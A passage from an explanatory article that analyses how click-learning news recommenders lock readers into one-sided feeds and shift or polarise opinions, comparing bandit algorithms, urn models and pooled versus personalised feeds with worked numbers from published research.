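where the latest result is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Consider the reader from the running example in a feed where −1 leads, with the click rates at their long-run values of 0.65 and 0.35. The table gives the number of consecutive clicks on friendly headlines that +1 would need to catch up, assuming that the rate for −1 stays where it is. The final column compares the gap of 0.30 with the typical size of the errors that chance produces in it, measured as a standard deviation.

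| Headlines so far | Times +1 shown | Consecutive clicks +1 needs to overtake | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 43 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 215 | 9.7 |

After 100 headlines, a reversal needs only moderate luck. After 1,000 it is extremely unlikely, and after 5,000 it is close to impossible. Each new headline is another chance for a reversal, but the probability falls roughly exponentially as the history grows, so the probabilities add up to a finite total even over an endless run. When that total is finite, reversals happen only a finite number of times (the Borel–Cantelli lemma), so each run should eventually settle on one side and stay there.

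This argument is a sketch based on the equations, not a proof. It treats the reader's clicks as independent of each other and the opinion as already settled, but each friendly headline makes the reader slightly more likely to click the next one. A complete proof would have to show that this dependence is too weak to matter. It probably is, because the effect of any single headline on the opinion fades within about ten steps.

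The same calculation explains why the published run switched from −1 to +1. The gap between the click rates is 0.30 when −1 leads and 0.60 when +1 leads. After 100 headlines, a −1 majority is 1.4 standard deviations from a reversal, while a +1 majority is more than three. If the reader in the example changes feeds, they will most likely move towards +1, the side they originally favoured.

Endless exploration does not undo the lock-in, because the standard guarantee for bandits assumes that click rates stay fixed, and here they don't. Collecting more data of the same kind only reinforces the recommender's choice.

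### A proof for a related model

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) comes closest to a proof, though for a different model. The recommender in this model also learns from the whole history, so its updates shrink like 1/t, where t is the number of recommendations so far. Each recommendation pulls the user's preferences towards the recommended item. Because the updates keep shrinking, the random fluctuations average out, and in the long run the system behaves like a smooth, deterministic flow. The researchers could then look for the points where this flow comes to rest.

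The number of resting points depends on how strongly the recommender exploits what it has learned. If it explores a lot, there is only one, and the user ends up there whatever their initial preferences. Above a critical level of exploitation, there can be several, and the starting point determines which one the user reaches. In an example with three items, users with three different initial preferences all ended up in the same place when the exploitation setting was 7. At 8, with everything else unchanged, they ended up in different places.

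Their model becomes easy to follow if there are only two items, at +1 and −1. The user has no prejudice in this model, so the long-run opinion is equal to the average position shown. The recommender's rule makes that average equal to tanh(a × opinion), where a is the strength of exploitation and tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to +1. A resting point is therefore an opinion that satisfies:

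opinion = tanh(a × opinion)

If a is 1 or less, the only solution is zero. If a is 2, there are three: zero, +0.96 and −0.96.

The middle resting point is unstable, although Lankireddy and colleagues state as a theorem that every resting point is stable, meaning that a system that starts close to one returns to it. Suppose a = 2 and a user has a slight leaning of 0.1. The recommender will show a feed with an average position of about 0.2. This is more one-sided than the user, so the user's opinion moves further from zero. The two outer points do attract the user, and early random clicks can decide which of them wins. With this correction, the result is more like the one for news headlines, where no run stays at the undecided middle either.

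Their result supports the idea that averaging over the whole history makes the outcome permanent, but it does not carry over directly to the news app. Their recommender changes its choices gradually as its estimates change, whereas the news app's jumps from 5% to 95% as soon as one click rate overtakes the other. A bigger difference is that their users become harder to influence over time, at the same rate as the recommender's updates shrink. The researchers justify this with evidence that people's first experiences shape their preferences most. The news app's reader is as easy to influence after 5,000 headlines as after five. If that reader stays locked in, the recommender's averaging over the whole history must be responsible, because the opinion itself could reverse in two steps.

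Lankireddy and colleagues found that the ratio between the user's and the recommender's rates of change does not affect where the resting points are. Similarly, the limits on prejudice in the two-position model do not depend on the speed parameter β.

### What a shorter memory would do

If the long memory makes the lock-in permanent, a recommender that forgot old clicks should behave differently. There is also a statistical reason to forget them. George and Powell (2006) explain that a step size of 1/n, which weights every observation equally, produces the most precise unbiased estimate if the quantity being estimated has a fixed average. That condition does not hold when a reader's opinion responds to the feed. The usual alternative is a constant step size, which gives recent results more weight and lets older ones fade.

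A simple version would base each click rate on only the last ten showings of that position. The example's reader in the hostile feed clicks on 65% of the hostile headlines and 35% of the friendly ones. If the clicks are independent, the last ten friendly headlines will have more clicks than the last ten hostile ones about 5% of the time. This figure is the same after 100 headlines as after 5,000, because the amount of evidence never grows, so a reversal will happen sooner or later.

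Switching to +1 could still take about 200 headlines, because the recommender shows +1 only once in twenty headlines and has to replace all ten results for that position. But once +1 gets ahead, the recommender shows mostly +1 headlines, the opinion crosses zero within a few steps, and the new clicks reinforce the change.

The reverse switch would be much rarer. In the friendly feed, the reader clicks on 80% of +1 items and 20% of −1 items, so −1 would be ahead on the last ten showings only about once in 1,800 times. The reader would therefore spend most of the time in the friendly feed, which agrees with their prejudice and also gets the company more clicks. For a reader with no prejudice, a switch would be equally likely from either feed, and a recommender with a short memory would keep switching between them.

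These figures come from the model's equations, not from simulations, and assume that the opinion stays close to its average for the feed. The direction of the effect should be reliable, but the exact percentages are less so.

For an actual reader, how many headlines a majority lasts may matter more than whether it is mathematically permanent. Each step in the model is one headline about the congestion charge, not one visit to the app. If the app shows the reader one such headline a day, the first 100 take more than three months, and 1,000 take almost three years. The city could make its decision while the feed was still in the early phase, when luck can reverse the majority. A majority that would have collapsed after 300 headlines would then have lasted as long as the question was open.

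## Would a different learning algorithm avoid the lock-in?

The news app uses one of the crudest learning rules available. How much a better one would help depends on why the wrong position got ahead. A recommender that has seen too few clicks can misjudge a reader whose views never change. The reader, or the audience as a whole, can also change to fit what the recommender shows. Good algorithms almost eliminate the misjudgement, but some of them do badly when people change.

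### Getting stuck on a reader who never changes

When a resident's opinion stays fixed at 0.30, the news app recovers from an unlucky start because it keeps exploring. If it never explored (ε = 0), it would be a greedy algorithm, which always shows the position with the higher click rate so far. The resident ignores 35% of friendly headlines and clicks on 35% of hostile ones, so after one headline of each kind there is a 0.35 × 0.35 chance, or about 12%, that only the hostile one has a click. The app then never shows the friendly position (+1) again. On average, the greedy algorithm loses at least 37 clicks per thousand headlines, however long it runs.

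Collecting more data at the start helps less than one might expect. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) studied the problem for online reviews. Customers arrive one at a time, see all the past ratings of two products, and buy the one that looks better. Nobody has a reason to try the one that looks worse for the benefit of later customers, so the crowd behaves like a greedy algorithm.

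Learning can fail because every early buyer of the better product is disappointed. This quickly becomes unlikely as the number of early buyers grows: the resident above would ignore ten friendly headlines in a row only about once in 36,000 tries. But Banihashem and colleagues proved that failure is much more common when the options are close in quality. If each product starts with N ratings and the gap in quality is smaller than roughly 1/√N, the probability that nobody ever buys the better product again is at least of order 1/√N. Quadrupling the initial data only halves that minimum. For larger gaps, the minimum shrinks exponentially with N × gap². Lasting failures therefore tend to involve options that are nearly as good as each other, so each customer loses little from a wrong choice.

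Greedy algorithms can work well when they have some information about each user and the users are varied enough. Banihashem and colleagues cite earlier proofs of this, though the proofs need strong assumptions. A varied audience leads the algorithm to try both options even though it isn't designed to explore.

### Why recorded click rates mislead

Click records are biased when an algorithm uses them to decide what to show. For example, a reader with no preference might click on half of all headlines. If a greedy recommender chooses the headlines and breaks ties by tossing a coin, the click rate recorded for +1 after three headlines will be 0.44 on average, not 0.50.

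If the first +1 headline gets a click, the recommender is likely to show another, and the recorded click rate tends to fall back towards the true rate. If the first one gets no click, the recommender is likely to switch to another kind of headline, so the recorded rate stays too low. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) uses this asymmetry to prove that recorded averages are biased downwards under a broad class of algorithms that favour whatever has done well so far.

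A company can also make the opposite mistake. In the same three-headline example, the click rate of whichever position is ahead averages 0.69, although the reader has no preference. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that choosing which option to report because it did well, or stopping the test at a favourable moment, biases the average upwards. The net bias can be upward or downward. Someone who checks only the winner's click rate may therefore overestimate how much readers like it, while the loser's record understates its appeal.

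For a reader who never changes, both errors fade if the recommender keeps testing both positions. The news app does this at random, while better algorithms test whichever position they have less data on.

### Algorithms that go back and check

Researchers compare bandit algorithms by their regret, which is the number of clicks an algorithm loses compared with always showing the best option. For the unchanging resident, exploring 5% of the time loses 15 clicks per thousand headlines however long the app runs, so regret grows in proportion to the number of headlines, T. The best algorithms reduce regret to order ln T, the natural logarithm of T, which only doubles as T grows from a thousand to a million.

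One such algorithm is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". It gives each position a score and shows the one with the higher score. In a common version, the score is:

score = click rate + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the current headline and n is how often the recommender has shown that position. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the recommender shows the position and creeps up while the position waits.

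After the unlucky start, UCB shows −1 next, but the bonus for −1 falls with every showing. After another two to four hostile headlines, depending on how many the reader clicks on, the score for +1 overtakes the score for −1. UCB then goes back to +1, even if the reader has clicked on every hostile headline. The news app would take 20 headlines on average to go back.

Thompson sampling reaches a similar result through randomness. For each position, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible click rates, starting with all rates equally likely and updating after every showing. Each time, it draws one value from each distribution and shows the position with the higher value. After the unlucky start, it would show +1 with probability 1/6, compared with 1/20 for the news app. As evidence builds, the distributions narrow and it tries the weaker position less often.

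The bonus has to grow with the length of the run, T. Banihashem and colleagues found that when customers allow for uncertainty by a fixed amount, η, the crowd still fails with a probability of at least e^(−cη), for some constant c. Regret falls to order ln T only if η grows like ln T, as it does in UCB. Customers who are pessimistic about little-known products fail about as often as those who take the averages at face value, but a small share of optimists can gather enough information to protect everyone else from most failures.

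A better algorithm therefore solves the problem for readers whose opinions never change, but the two-position model's equations are less encouraging for readers whose opinions do. If the reader in the running example clicks on all four hostile headlines that UCB shows after the unlucky start, their opinion has reached −0.20 by the time UCB shows +1 a second time. UCB and Thompson sampling also test the trailing position ever more rarely, so their feeds end up almost entirely one-sided. In the long run this is like setting ε to zero, which widens the range of prejudice in which either majority can last from ±0.9 to ±1. Their careful early testing should make a reader with a clear leaning less likely to end up in the wrong feed, but it won't get a reader out once they have settled there.

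### Urns and railway gauges

Luck can have lasting effects even if nobody misjudges anything. The standard example is an urn model named after the mathematician George Pólya, which starts with one black ball and one white ball. Each time, someone draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is black, the chance that the second is black rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The chance of drawing three black balls in a row is 1/4, compared with 1/8 for three heads in a row with a fair coin.

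As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the share of black balls less, so the share settles down. But the level it settles at is random, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. A perfect record of all the draws wouldn't prevent this, because the early draws actually changed the contents of the urn.

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied this kind of reasoning to technology. In his *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), people choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. Random events can then lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the most efficient, and ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily dislodge it. The central point is that small events do not always average out, as Arthur wrote in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies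 and Historical Small Events*. Four top journals rejected the original 1983 paper over six years because increasing returns seemed rare and esoteric, according to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur*.

Railways are a good example. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, explains that a track gauge is more useful to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it. The comparison with the news app is not exact, because reading an argument against the congestion charge changes the reader without making the argument more accurate.

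Pólya's urn leaves the losing colour with some share of the draws. For one option to take over completely, past success has to increase future choices more strongly than it does in the urn. *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) models customers who choose a product with probability proportional to F(n), where n is the product's past successes plus a starting bias. One product ends up with all the customers if the infinite sum 1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + … is finite. The sum is infinite when F(n) = n, as in Pólya's urn, so no monopoly forms, but it is about 1.64 when F(n) = n², so one product takes over.

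The proof treats the market as a race. Each product's next success arrives after a random wait whose average is proportional to 1/F(n). If these waits add up to a finite total, a product can collect infinitely many successes in a finite time, and the first to do so shuts out the rest. Better products have shorter waits on average, but a worse one can still win because the waits are random.

The same feedback can also work in the company's favour. Zhou and colleagues propose that the company pay customers to try every product until the best one is clear, then pay them to choose that one until it has produced at least half of all successes. Once the payments stop, self-reinforcement steers later customers towards it. Under suitable conditions on F, both total payments and regret grow only like ln T. But if F grows faster than any power of n, no policy can keep both low.

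### When success attracts like-minded readers

Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, combine an urn model with a bandit problem. Each visitor uses the platform once, and the platform cannot observe what they like. Visitors click only if they are shown an item they like, and then with a fixed probability that depends on the item. Past clicks change who visits but not what any individual likes. The chance that a visitor likes an item is proportional to (past clicks on the item + its initial popularity)^α. For instance, a news site that gets clicks on liberal articles attracts more liberals.

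A small example shows how this misleads the platform. Suppose item A gets a click from 50% of the people who like it and item B from 30%, with α = 1 and an initial popularity of 1 each. If B gets the first four clicks, a visitor likes B with probability 5/6 and A with probability 1/6. Showing A then gets a click 8% of the time, and showing B gets one 25% of the time. The platform measures both rates correctly, but B's rate is three times A's even though A is the better item.

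The table gives the order of growth in regret that Shah and colleagues found, with four strengths of feedback as examples. The right-hand column is for a platform that shows items at random for a while and then commits to whichever got more clicks.

| Strength of feedback (α) | Best that any algorithm can do | UCB | Random trial, then commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ln T | ln T | ln T |
| 0.5 | √(T ln T) | T | At least √T × ln T |
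| 1 | (ln T)² | T | At least a power of T |
| 2 | (ln T)² | T | T |

With any feedback of this form, UCB goes from the best possible growth in regret to the worst. Shah and colleagues proved that the best item may never get a click. When UCB shows that item to someone who doesn't like it, the item's score falls, so UCB shows it less often. Meanwhile, other items collect clicks and attract their own supporters, which makes the next visitor even less likely to want the best item. UCB's optimism protects it against bad luck when the audience is fixed, but here it produces early successes that shift the audience for a long time.

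More exploration isn't enough either, because random trials let the more successful items build a following before there is enough data to identify the best one. Shah and colleagues' solution, Balanced Exploration, always shows the item with the fewest clicks, which keeps the groups of supporters about the same size. Once every item reaches a target number of clicks, the algorithm commits to the one that needed the fewest showings. Its regret comes close to the best possible at every strength of feedback. In simulations with two items and α = 1, the random trial did about as badly as UCB, while Balanced Exploration did well without much tuning.

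For a news site, though, low regret means the most clickable position wins. Shah and colleagues compare every algorithm with one that shows the best item from the first day, which eventually makes almost every visitor a supporter of that item. With Balanced Exploration, the winner no longer depends on luck, but the site still becomes one-sided.

### Faster and slower routes to the extremes

The other possibility is that the same people stay but their tastes change. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind compared several algorithms on this problem. They let a user's interest in an item be any number, positive or negative, and asked when repeated exposure would push it past any limit.

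They proved two theorems about a user's interest in an item that the user sees again and again. The first assumes that the interest always has a chance of rising when it is at or above some threshold, and a chance of falling when it is at or below it. Under a mild continuity condition, the interest will then sooner or later pass any limit, though it may come back. The second theorem also assumes that the steps are bounded in size and that, far from zero, the average step is away from zero by at least a fixed amount. The interest then goes to plus or minus infinity and does not return.

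The reader in the running example doesn't meet these conditions, because prejudice stops their opinion from rising past 0.65, however many friendly headlines they see.

The theorems do apply to the DeepMind simulations, which had 100 items and showed five at a time for 5,000 steps. Each item had its own small step size, drawn at random. For most of the items that came to dominate, a click raised the user's interest and a refusal to click lowered it. Averaged over 30 runs, interests moved away from their starting points at different speeds, from fastest to slowest:

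1. an "optimal oracle" that knew which items changed the user's interest most per click
2. an oracle that knew the user's current interests exactly
3. Thompson sampling
4. UCB
5. random recommendations

Even random recommendations led to drift, so in this model the choice of algorithm affects how fast interests become extreme, but not whether they do. The order also suggests that a more accurate recommender can be worse for the user, because the optimal oracle maximises long-run clicks by finding the items that hook the user fastest.

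Jiang and colleagues found that a little exploration, added as random noise in the ordinary oracle's rankings, sped up the drift. Without noise, the oracle tended to keep showing whatever the user liked at the start. With noise, it sometimes found items that reinforced themselves more strongly, and kept showing those. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. The news app has just two positions, with equal and opposite effects, so exploration can't find a stronger item there, but it might in an app with hundreds of articles of varying intensity.

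Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, repeated this kind of simulation with Thompson sampling, ε-greedy, an oracle and random recommendations. Random noise in the user's interests did not stop the drift under any of them. The drift was limited when users sometimes lost interest and started afresh, and this mattered more in these simulations than the recommender's learning rule. By their formula, if a user has a 1% chance of a complete reset at each step, the expected interest in an item stays below about 0.5. If the chance is 0.1%, the limit is about 5.

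### A recommender that responds gradually

Every learning algorithm so far has ended up strongly favouring one option. A softmax recommender can avoid this, because it turns a small difference in its estimates into a small difference in how often it shows each item. It recommends each item with a probability proportional to e^(a × estimated value). The parameter a measures exploitation. When a is zero the recommendations are random, and when it is very large they are greedy.

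This is the rule in the model by Lankireddy and colleagues, whose two-item version led to the equation opinion = tanh(a × opinion). To see where it comes from, call the recommender's estimate of the user's opinion θ. The estimated values of the items at +1 and −1 are then θ and −θ, so the average position shown is:

(e^(aθ) − e^(−aθ)) / (e^(aθ) + e^(−aθ)) = tanh(aθ)

At a resting point, the estimate is correct and the opinion, y, equals the average position shown, so y = tanh(ay). The curve tanh(ay) has slope a at zero and flattens out on both sides. If a is 1 or less, the curve meets the straight line y only at zero. If a is greater than 1, the curve starts steeper than the line and crosses it again on each side. Lankireddy and colleagues' general theorem guarantees a single resting point when a is below a critical value that depends on the items, which is also 1 for this pair.

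| Exploitation (a) | Resting opinions | Share of the less-shown position at the outer points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | – |
| 1.1 | 0 and ±0.50 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0 and ±0.86 | 7% |
| 2 | 0 and ±0.96 | 2% |

Small departures from zero, where tanh(aθ) is nearly aθ, show exactly when the middle point becomes unstable. On a suitable time scale, the system then follows two equations:

rate of change of θ = y − θ

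rate of change of y = ρ × (aθ − y)

where ρ is how fast the user changes relative to the recommender. The matrix of this system has determinant ρ(1 − a). When a is above 1, the determinant is negative, which means that departures in one direction grow, so the balanced point is unstable. Lankireddy and colleagues' stability theorem misses this because their calculation left out the aθ term, through which the recommender responds to its own estimate.

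Users can be very slow to leave the middle, because both they and the recommender change less and less over time. With a = 1.5 and ρ = 1, a slight leaning doubles only after the number of recommendations has grown about 22-fold, so a user could look undecided for years.

The same approach works for the reader of the news app, whose prejudice makes lock-in harder. Suppose the app applied softmax to the two click rates, with an exploitation parameter b. The click rates differ by the reader's opinion, so the long-run opinion has to satisfy:

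opinion = (α × prejudice + γ × tanh(b × opinion / 2)) / (α + γ)

This has only one solution, whatever the prejudice, as long as b is no more than 2(α + γ)/γ, which is 4 with the running example's weights. When b is 4, the reader with a prejudice of 0.30 ends up with an opinion of 0.55, whichever headlines got the first clicks. About 90% of the headlines in the feed are friendly, and the reader clicks on 72% of all those shown. Under the app's existing rule, the reader clicks on 77% of headlines in the friendly feed but 63.5% in the hostile one.

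A different algorithm can therefore remove this lock-in, at least on average and once the click rates have settled. The company would lose clicks, mainly from undecided readers. With b = 4, a reader with no prejudice keeps getting a balanced feed and clicks on half of it. Under the existing rule, the same reader would be pushed to one side and click on about 70% of the feed. The safe value of b also depends on how easily readers are influenced, which the company would have to estimate.

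### Recommenders that share what they learn

In a 2025 thesis, Lankireddy and colleagues extended their model to several users who share one set of estimates. The recommender describes each user by a list of features and treats users with similar features alike.

One simulation had two users with nearly identical features and a third who was very different. When one of the similar users made only 2% of the visits, the recommender could not tell the two apart. It gave them similar recommendations, and they ended up with the same preferences. When each made 49% of the visits, the recommender learned to distinguish them and their preferences diverged. An infrequent visitor can therefore end up with the majority preference that another user's early clicks created.

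In another simulation, with 100 users, about 70 came to prefer the same item. After a change to the features helped the recommender learn users' preferences accurately, all 100 did. Their preferences were easier to predict once everyone preferred the same item.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) similarly argues that language models that learn from their users' preferences while also influencing them may lock in a whole group's views. It adds that personalising the models would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In the news app, keeping separate counts for each reader would stop one reader's chance clicks from affecting what others see, but each reader's own clicks would still shape what the app shows them, which would in turn influence their later clicks.

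All the learning algorithms in this comparison treat a click as evidence about a fixed taste. A recommender could instead track how opinions move and adjust its choices. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) lists such policies as a direction for future research. Whether they would help depends on their goal. DeepMind's optimal oracle had exact information about how its recommendations changed the user, and because it used that information to maximise clicks, it drove interests to extremes faster than anything else in the test.

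## Does the loop make people more extreme, and does it split a population?

Whether the loop makes a single reader more extreme depends on the baseline. One baseline is the reader's prejudice, the opinion they would have kept if neither the app nor anything else had influenced them. Another is the opinion they would have reached if the app had chosen its headlines by coin flips. The second comparison isolates the effect of learning from clicks, because the reader sees headlines in both cases.

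### One reader, two baselines

A coin-flip feed shows both positions equally often, so the average position shown is zero and the reader's long-run opinion is:

α × prejudice / (α + γ)

With the running example's weights (α = γ = 0.15), this is half the prejudice. A resident who starts at 0.30 in favour of the congestion charge drifts down to 0.15. Rossi and colleagues use the term "opinion distortion" for the gap between this result and the long-run opinion under a recommender that learns:

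opinion distortion = ± γ × (1 − 2ε) / (α + γ)

At ε = 0.05, the distortion is ±0.45. The formula does not include prejudice, so the recommender moves a committed supporter as far from the coin-flip result as it moves an undecided reader.

| Prejudice | Coin-flip feed | +1 leads | −1 leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.10 | +0.05 | +0.50 | −0.40 |
| 0.30 | +0.15 | +0.60 | −0.30 |
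| 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.75 | −0.15 |
| 0.95 | +0.475 | +0.925 | Cannot last |

The comparison with the prejudice is less uniform. If the reader's own side leads, the formula for the long-run opinion rearranges to:

change in opinion = γ / (α + γ) × (1 − 2ε − prejudice)

Whatever the weights, the reader therefore becomes more extreme only if their prejudice is weaker than 1 − 2ε, which is 0.90 here. An undecided reader moves by 0.45, and one who starts at 0.60 moves by only 0.15. A reader who starts at 0.95 becomes slightly less extreme, because one headline in twenty still supports the opposite view.

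If the other side leads, the reader can change sides without becoming more extreme. The reader in the running example goes from 0.30 to −0.30, which is just as far from zero. A reader who changes sides ends up more extreme than they began only if their prejudice was weaker than γ(1 − 2ε) / (2α + γ), which is 0.30 with the running example's weights. A reader who starts at 0.10 ends up at −0.40, which is more extreme, and one who starts at 0.60 ends up at −0.15, which is milder.

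A measure of extremity can miss the largest shifts in opinion. A reader who goes from 0.60 to −0.15 has moved five times as far as one who goes from 0.60 to 0.75, but only the second counts as having become more extreme.

Rossi and colleagues conclude that personalised recommendations typically drive users towards more extreme opinions. They base this partly on a plot of final opinions against prejudices, in which a large majority of runs ended further from zero than they began. The plot uses α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10, for which the formulas predict exceptions in runs with a prejudice beyond 0.90 and in reversed runs with a prejudice between 0.18 and 0.45. How often people in a real city would become more extreme depends on how many start near the middle, where the effect is strongest.

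Compared with the coin-flip baseline, a feed that favours their side leaves the firmest supporters more extreme. A reader who starts at 0.95 becomes slightly milder in such a feed, but still ends up almost twice as extreme as they would in a coin-flip feed. This comparison assumes that people absorb headlines they disagree with. If only clicked articles affected opinions, as in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, a coin-flip feed would not moderate readers on average, and the two baselines would coincide.

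### Many readers with separate counts

Rossi and colleagues modelled one reader at a time, so the results below for whole audiences are derivations from their equations, not their own findings. These derivations assume that residents share the same weights and never discuss the charge with each other.

Suppose a thousand residents start with no opinion about the charge, and the app keeps separate counts for each. About half will end up in a camp near +0.45 and half in a camp near −0.45. The average opinion is still zero, but the standard deviation has risen from 0 to 0.45. Occasional contrary headlines keep each resident's opinion fluctuating, but with a standard deviation of only about 0.09, so the camps barely overlap. With coin-flip feeds, the same residents would form a single group around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.21.

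In this case the recommender both extremises individuals and splits the population. Chance alone determines who joins which camp.

Everyone in a population can become more extreme without the population splitting. If every resident of a city starts at 0.60, with weights α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10, only a feed in favour of the charge can last. Everyone moves to 0.70, which is more extreme, but they remain as united as before. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* therefore measures how far opinions lie from the population's average separately from how far they lie from zero.

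Separate feeds can also widen an existing split. Using a richer model, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) found that a recommender built only to maximise engagement made users' opinions more clustered (*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*).

### One count for everybody

A pooled recommender adds up everybody's clicks. If all the residents use the app equally often, they click on a share 1/2 + 1/2 × the average opinion of the +1 headlines, and 1/2 − 1/2 × the average opinion of the −1 headlines. The two rates therefore differ by the average opinion, which replaces the single reader's opinion in every formula about lock-in. Either majority can last if the average prejudice is between −(γ/α)(1 − 2ε) and +(γ/α)(1 − 2ε).

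Once one position leads, it leads in every feed and pulls everyone in the same direction. The table shows how two residents, who start at +0.60 and −0.60, move with the running example's weights.

| Feed | Supporter | Opponent | Gap | Average distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | +0.60 | −0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Coin flips | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Personalised, each sees mostly their own side | +0.75 | −0.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
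| Personalised, each sees mostly the opposing side | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Pooled, +1 leads | +0.75 | +0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Personalised feeds that match the residents' prejudices widen the gap between their opinions from 1.20 to 1.50. The pooled feed narrows it from 1.20 to 0.60 and moves the opponent to mild support. Coin flips also give a gap of 0.60, because the pooled feed adds the same 0.45 to both residents' coin-flip opinions. In this model, a pooled recommender moves the whole population towards one end but can't divide people who respond to headlines in the same way.

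A pooled feed can create some disagreement if people respond to it differently. Two neutral residents, one with α = γ = 0.15 and the other with α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10, would move to 0.45 and 0.30 respectively, which differ but are on the same side of neutral.

Other work suggests the same, although much of it measures what people click on rather than what they believe. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) claims that users behave more alike when a recommender learns from data shaped by its earlier recommendations. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) used an economic model of ranked lists in *Ranking for engagement* and found that personalised rankings increased polarisation more than one ranking shared by all users did. They measured polarisation by comparing the items that left-wing and right-wing users click on.

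The company has a reason to prefer separate counts, because the two residents click on 84% of headlines when each sees mostly their own side, compared with 70% under the pooled feed.

### Whose opinion wins in a pooled feed?

The pooled recommender follows the average opinion rather than the number of people on each side. Suppose 60 residents mildly favour the charge at +0.10 and 40 firmly oppose it at −0.50. The average is −0.14, so headlines against the charge get more clicks, and the feed will probably settle on them. If it does, the 60 supporters eventually move to −0.40 and the 40 opponents to −0.70, so all 100 residents oppose the charge.

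Frequent visitors also have more influence, because they contribute more showings and clicks. If 70 residents support the charge at +0.30 and 30 oppose it at −0.30, but each opponent opens the app five times as often, the average over visits is about −0.11. The early click rates would again favour the minority's side.

A recommender can also partly pool clicks across groups. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025) give left-wing, centrist and right-wing users separate rankings. In each group's ranking, a click from another group counts 1 − λ times as much as a click from the group itself. At λ = 0, everyone sees the same ranking, and at λ = 1, only the group's own clicks count.

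In the two-position model, a similar discount shows that a little personalisation can sustain a split. Suppose equal numbers of residents are at +0.60 and −0.60, and each camp already sees mostly headlines for its own side. If the supporters' counts include the opponents' showings and clicks at half weight, headlines for the charge (+1) have a click rate of 0.86 and headlines against it have a rate of 0.80. The second rate is high because most headlines against the charge went to opponents, who like them. But +1 still has the higher rate, so the supporters' feed does not change.

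By the same calculation, any discount on the other camp's data leaves each side ahead in its own counts. But with a discount of only 10%, the gap is less than one percentage point, and chance could easily reverse it.

### Does a common feed always pull people along?

The pooled result assumes that a headline influences people equally, however much they disagree with it. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) models people who also influence one another and who give less weight to a recommendation the further it is from their own opinion. The recommender keeps sending everybody the same message rather than learning from clicks, and the paper examines how the audience responds to messages of different strengths.

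If a message is moderate, its audience can reach only one consensus, at the message's own position. Above a critical strength, 0.78 in the paper's example, a second stable consensus appears far from that position. By the paper's equation, an audience that agrees on 0.20 would gradually move to 0.70 if the message were at 0.70. A message at 0.90 would backfire, and the audience would fall back to about 0.05.

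Part of that fall comes from how the equation treats rejection. A message that a person ignores completely counts as a recommendation of zero, so it pulls their opinion towards neutrality instead of leaving it unchanged. The result is therefore better evidence that a distant message can fail to persuade people than that it will push their opinions further away. For the news app, it suggests that a pooled feed might not bring firm opponents of the charge as far as +0.15.

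### Why luck matters less in a large audience

A single reader can get stuck because their opinion adjusts within about 3.3 headlines, often before the recommender has tried the trailing position, which it does only once in 20 headlines. When the recommender pools data from 1,000 readers, it tries the trailing position about 165 times before opinions adjust, because each reader still needs about 3.3 headlines, or about 3,300 across the audience.

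If the average prejudice is 0.30, those trials will almost certainly expose an early fluke. Most readers will not yet have seen enough headlines to change their minds, so they will click on about 65% of friendly headlines and 35% of hostile ones. The position the audience prefers at the start therefore takes the lead while that preference still exists.

Chance can still determine which side wins if the audience starts almost evenly divided, because there is little preference to detect. A click rate based on 165 trials has a standard error of about 0.04, so in an audience of 1,000, random variation could easily hide an average opinion much closer to zero than that. For a million readers, the standard error is about 0.001. By this rough guide, a large audience has to be much closer to an even split for chance to determine the winner.

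The other exception is a system that fixes its choice after only a few clicks. Suppose an editor shows each position to ten readers with an average opinion of 0.30, then gives the whole city whichever got more clicks. The hostile headline wins about 5% of the time. If the editor tests each on a hundred readers, this happens about five times in a million. After a wrong choice, the feed is completely hostile and the audience's average opinion falls to −0.35. People then click on about two-thirds of what they see, which makes the choice look sensible.

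A large pooled audience mostly removes the arbitrary element in lock-in, but not the amplification. A million readers with an average opinion of 0.02 would almost certainly get a feed that is 95% in favour of the charge, and their average opinion would rise to 0.46.

### When everyone moves and the population does not

People's opinions can also change a lot while the overall distribution of opinions stays the same. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) showed this in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, which extends the two-position model to a large population.

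Their users follow the same opinion rule with the same weights, but have different prejudices. Opinions and items can take any value, not only those between −1 and +1. Each user has a separate feed, and the recommender earns a larger reward the closer an item is to that user's opinion. It normally repeats whichever past item earned the largest single reward. At the first step, and at every T-th step after that, it explores by drawing an item at random from a fixed distribution.

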